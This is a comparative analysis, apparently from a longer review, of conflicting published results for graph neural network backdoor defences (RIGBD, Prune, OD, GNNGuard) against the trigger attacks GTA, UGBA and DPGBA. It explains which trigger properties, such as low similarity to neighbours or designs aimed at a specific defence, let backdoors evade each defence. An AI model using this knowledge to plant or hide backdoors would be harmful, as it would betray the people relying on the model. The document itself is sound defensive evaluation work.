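Their account of the mechanism is hard to follow. They first say that RIGBD works against large attacks and fails against subtle ones, but a few sentences later they attribute its failure to large, dense triggers, which keep the backdoor active through their remaining edges when RIGBD drops some. Their results don't fit the second explanation. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA linked each poisoned node to its trigger by three edges, while GTA and UGBA used single trigger nodes. RIGBD should then have done worst against DPGBA, but it left an ASR of 61.48% against DPGBA, 94.64% against GTA and 0.00% against UGBA.

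### RIGBD may have unlearned the wrong class

RIGBD infers the target class from the single node it scores highest, so if that node is clean, RIGBD can unlearn the wrong class and leave the backdoor intact.

In the PRAETORIAN results on Pubmed, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy from 82.29% to 78.06% under UGBA, while ASR rose from 91.78% to 95.48%. Under DPGBA, accuracy fell from 83.36% to 78.64%, and ASR again rose slightly. RIGBD clearly changed the classifier, but it did not make the trigger less effective. In the other two papers, RIGBD's accuracy on Pubmed was between 83.7% and 85.2%.

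This mistake would be more likely in a smaller attack, because there are fewer poisoned nodes that could rank first. On OGB-arxiv, one of the 565 poisoned nodes should usually rank above all the clean ones, so some other factor would have to put a clean node first. Knowing which class RIGBD chose in Yang and colleagues' runs would confirm or rule out this explanation, but they don't report it.

### Defences applied only in training

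Yang and colleagues applied Prune and OD only during training, to treat all the defences alike. This left out the second half of each method, which removes triggers at test time.

The restriction can't explain the RIGBD results, because RIGBD makes all its changes during training. GNNGuard's protection is part of the model, so the restriction doesn't affect it either.

OD applied only in training lowered GTA's ASR to 0.00% on both Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and UGBA's to 1.72% or less, so a second pass at test time isn't always necessary. But on Cora and Pubmed, GTA's ASR remained at 98.49% and 94.85%. The paper doesn't report OD's recall, so it's unclear whether OD missed the triggers in training or the model responded to them without having learned them.

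### Thresholds

OD's original 3% threshold is too low to delete every trigger node when 40 nodes are poisoned on Cora, as in the RIGBD and CoGBD experiments. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where trigger nodes made up only about 1% of the training graph, OD stopped GTA in all three papers. The low threshold could explain the 59.56% in the CoGBD paper, and the 0.04% in the RIGBD paper if Zhang and colleagues used a higher one. This explanation is incomplete, because OD reduced UGBA to 0.00% in the same CoGBD experiments with the same number of trigger nodes. It can't explain the PRAETORIAN result, where OD did worst even though trigger nodes made up only about 1.4% of the Cora training graph.

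*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* doesn't give the thresholds it used for Prune and OD. Yang and colleagues started from each method's recommended settings where these existed, tuned them on a validation set and reported the best configuration. They describe this as favourable to the rival methods, but that depends on how they scored the validation results, which they don't explain beyond saying that they used no test-time trigger information. If they picked the settings with the highest accuracy on nodes without triggers, they would tend to pick the version of each defence that interfered least with training, which would also remove the fewest triggers.

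Two results are evidence against this suspicion. In the PRAETORIAN experiments, OD and Prune lowered clean accuracy under GTA on OGB-arxiv from 62.66% to 38.90% and 38.47%, respectively. Nobody tuning for accuracy would choose those settings unless accuracy on the validation nodes was very different from accuracy on the test nodes. All three papers report an ASR near zero here, but in the other two the same defences kept accuracy between 64% and 67%.

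### Attacks with the same name and different triggers

Each group trained its own trigger generators. Yang and colleagues tuned the attacks to be strong before any defence was applied. The CoGBD experiments searched over four learning rates and four network sizes and otherwise kept the official defaults.

The undefended ASR is a poor check on whether two groups ran the same attack. GTA reached 75.34% on OGB-arxiv in the RIGBD paper, compared with 92.72% and 93.68% in the other two. But RIGBD stopped the 92.72% version completely and had no effect on the 93.68% version. Two generators can be equally successful without a defence and still produce triggers that respond very differently to one.

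This is probably what happened with Prune and DPGBA, since nothing in DPGBA's objective makes a trigger node resemble the node it attaches to. In the CoGBD experiments on OGB-arxiv, the average similarity between trigger nodes and their neighbours was 0.09 for DPGBA and 0.80 for UGBA. Prune's original cut-off on that graph is about 0.8, so it should catch this version of DPGBA and miss UGBA. With Prune applied, the ASR was 0.16% for DPGBA and 92.73% for UGBA.

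The same pattern holds on Cora and Pubmed, where DPGBA's triggers were again below the original cut-offs and Prune lowered its ASR to 20.81% and 40.71%. The exception is Flickr, where DPGBA still succeeded 91.67% of the time under Prune even though its trigger nodes had a similarity of −0.10. This measure averages over all of a trigger node's neighbours, including other trigger nodes, so the similarity across the edge to the poisoned node may have been higher than the average.

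If this is right, the DPGBA triggers in the other two papers must have resembled their targets more closely, since Prune missed them. Neither paper reports that similarity. Releasing the poisoned graphs along with the code would let another group test a defence on the same triggers.

GNNGuard also assesses edges by similarity, so the same cause may apply to it. All three papers report clean accuracy between 78.1% and 78.9% for GNNGuard on Cora under DPGBA, which suggests that the groups ran much the same model. The number of poisoned nodes could explain the low ASR that the PRAETORIAN paper reports on Cora, but not the gap on Pubmed, where the RIGBD and CoGBD papers report ASRs of 44.12% and 96.08% with the same number of poisoned nodes.

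### Results that all three papers support

Some findings hold regardless of who ran the experiment:

- OD fails against DPGBA. The ASR was at least 90% on every graph in every paper.
- Prune fails against UGBA, with an ASR of at least 91% throughout, although the RIGBD paper probably copied its values for Cora and Pubmed from Prune's designers.
- On OGB-arxiv, OD stops GTA and UGBA, and Prune and GNNGuard stop GTA. No ASR was above 1.72%, though accuracy suffered in two of the PRAETORIAN results, as described above.
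- On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, RIGBD stops UGBA, with an ASR of 0.01% or less, and GNNGuard fails against DPGBA, with at least 88%.

The Flickr results deserve less weight, because the classifiers there get more than half of the clean nodes wrong.

UGBA was designed to evade Prune, and DPGBA to evade OD, so these two failures recur whichever group runs the tests. DPGBA was not designed to evade Prune, and Prune's failure against it disappears on three of the four graphs in the CoGBD experiments.

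The three papers disagree on whether RIGBD stops GTA or DPGBA. Two report attack success rates of at most 12.40%, and the third reports rates between 44.66% and 95.88%. It is also unclear whether OD works against GTA and UGBA on small graphs.

### Evaluations from outside the three groups

Each group tested its own method and reports an average ASR below 1% for it on these attacks. RIGBD is the only one of the three methods that the other groups also measured. Several members of the RIGBD team had helped create UGBA and Prune, or DPGBA and OD. They presumably knew how to run these methods properly, but they also had a stake in the comparison.

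The MAD and A2GBD papers add little independent evidence about Prune and OD, because both repeat some earlier figures exactly.

A Brock University thesis, *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Against Evasive Backdoor Attacks*, begins by systematically evaluating existing attacks and defences. It finds that no single defence protects completely and that combining several helps considerably. The first finding fits the results above, where every older defence fails against at least one attack in at least one paper.

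The thesis isn't a disinterested comparison either, because it proposes its own model, a higher-order GNN that passes messages between groups of nodes as well as single nodes. The model removes edges between dissimilar nodes and then filters outliers by clustering, so it combines the ideas behind Prune and OD. The thesis reports that the model strongly resists backdoor attacks. The combined attack from Liu and colleagues would be a hard test for this combination, because it evaded both Prune and OD on Cora.
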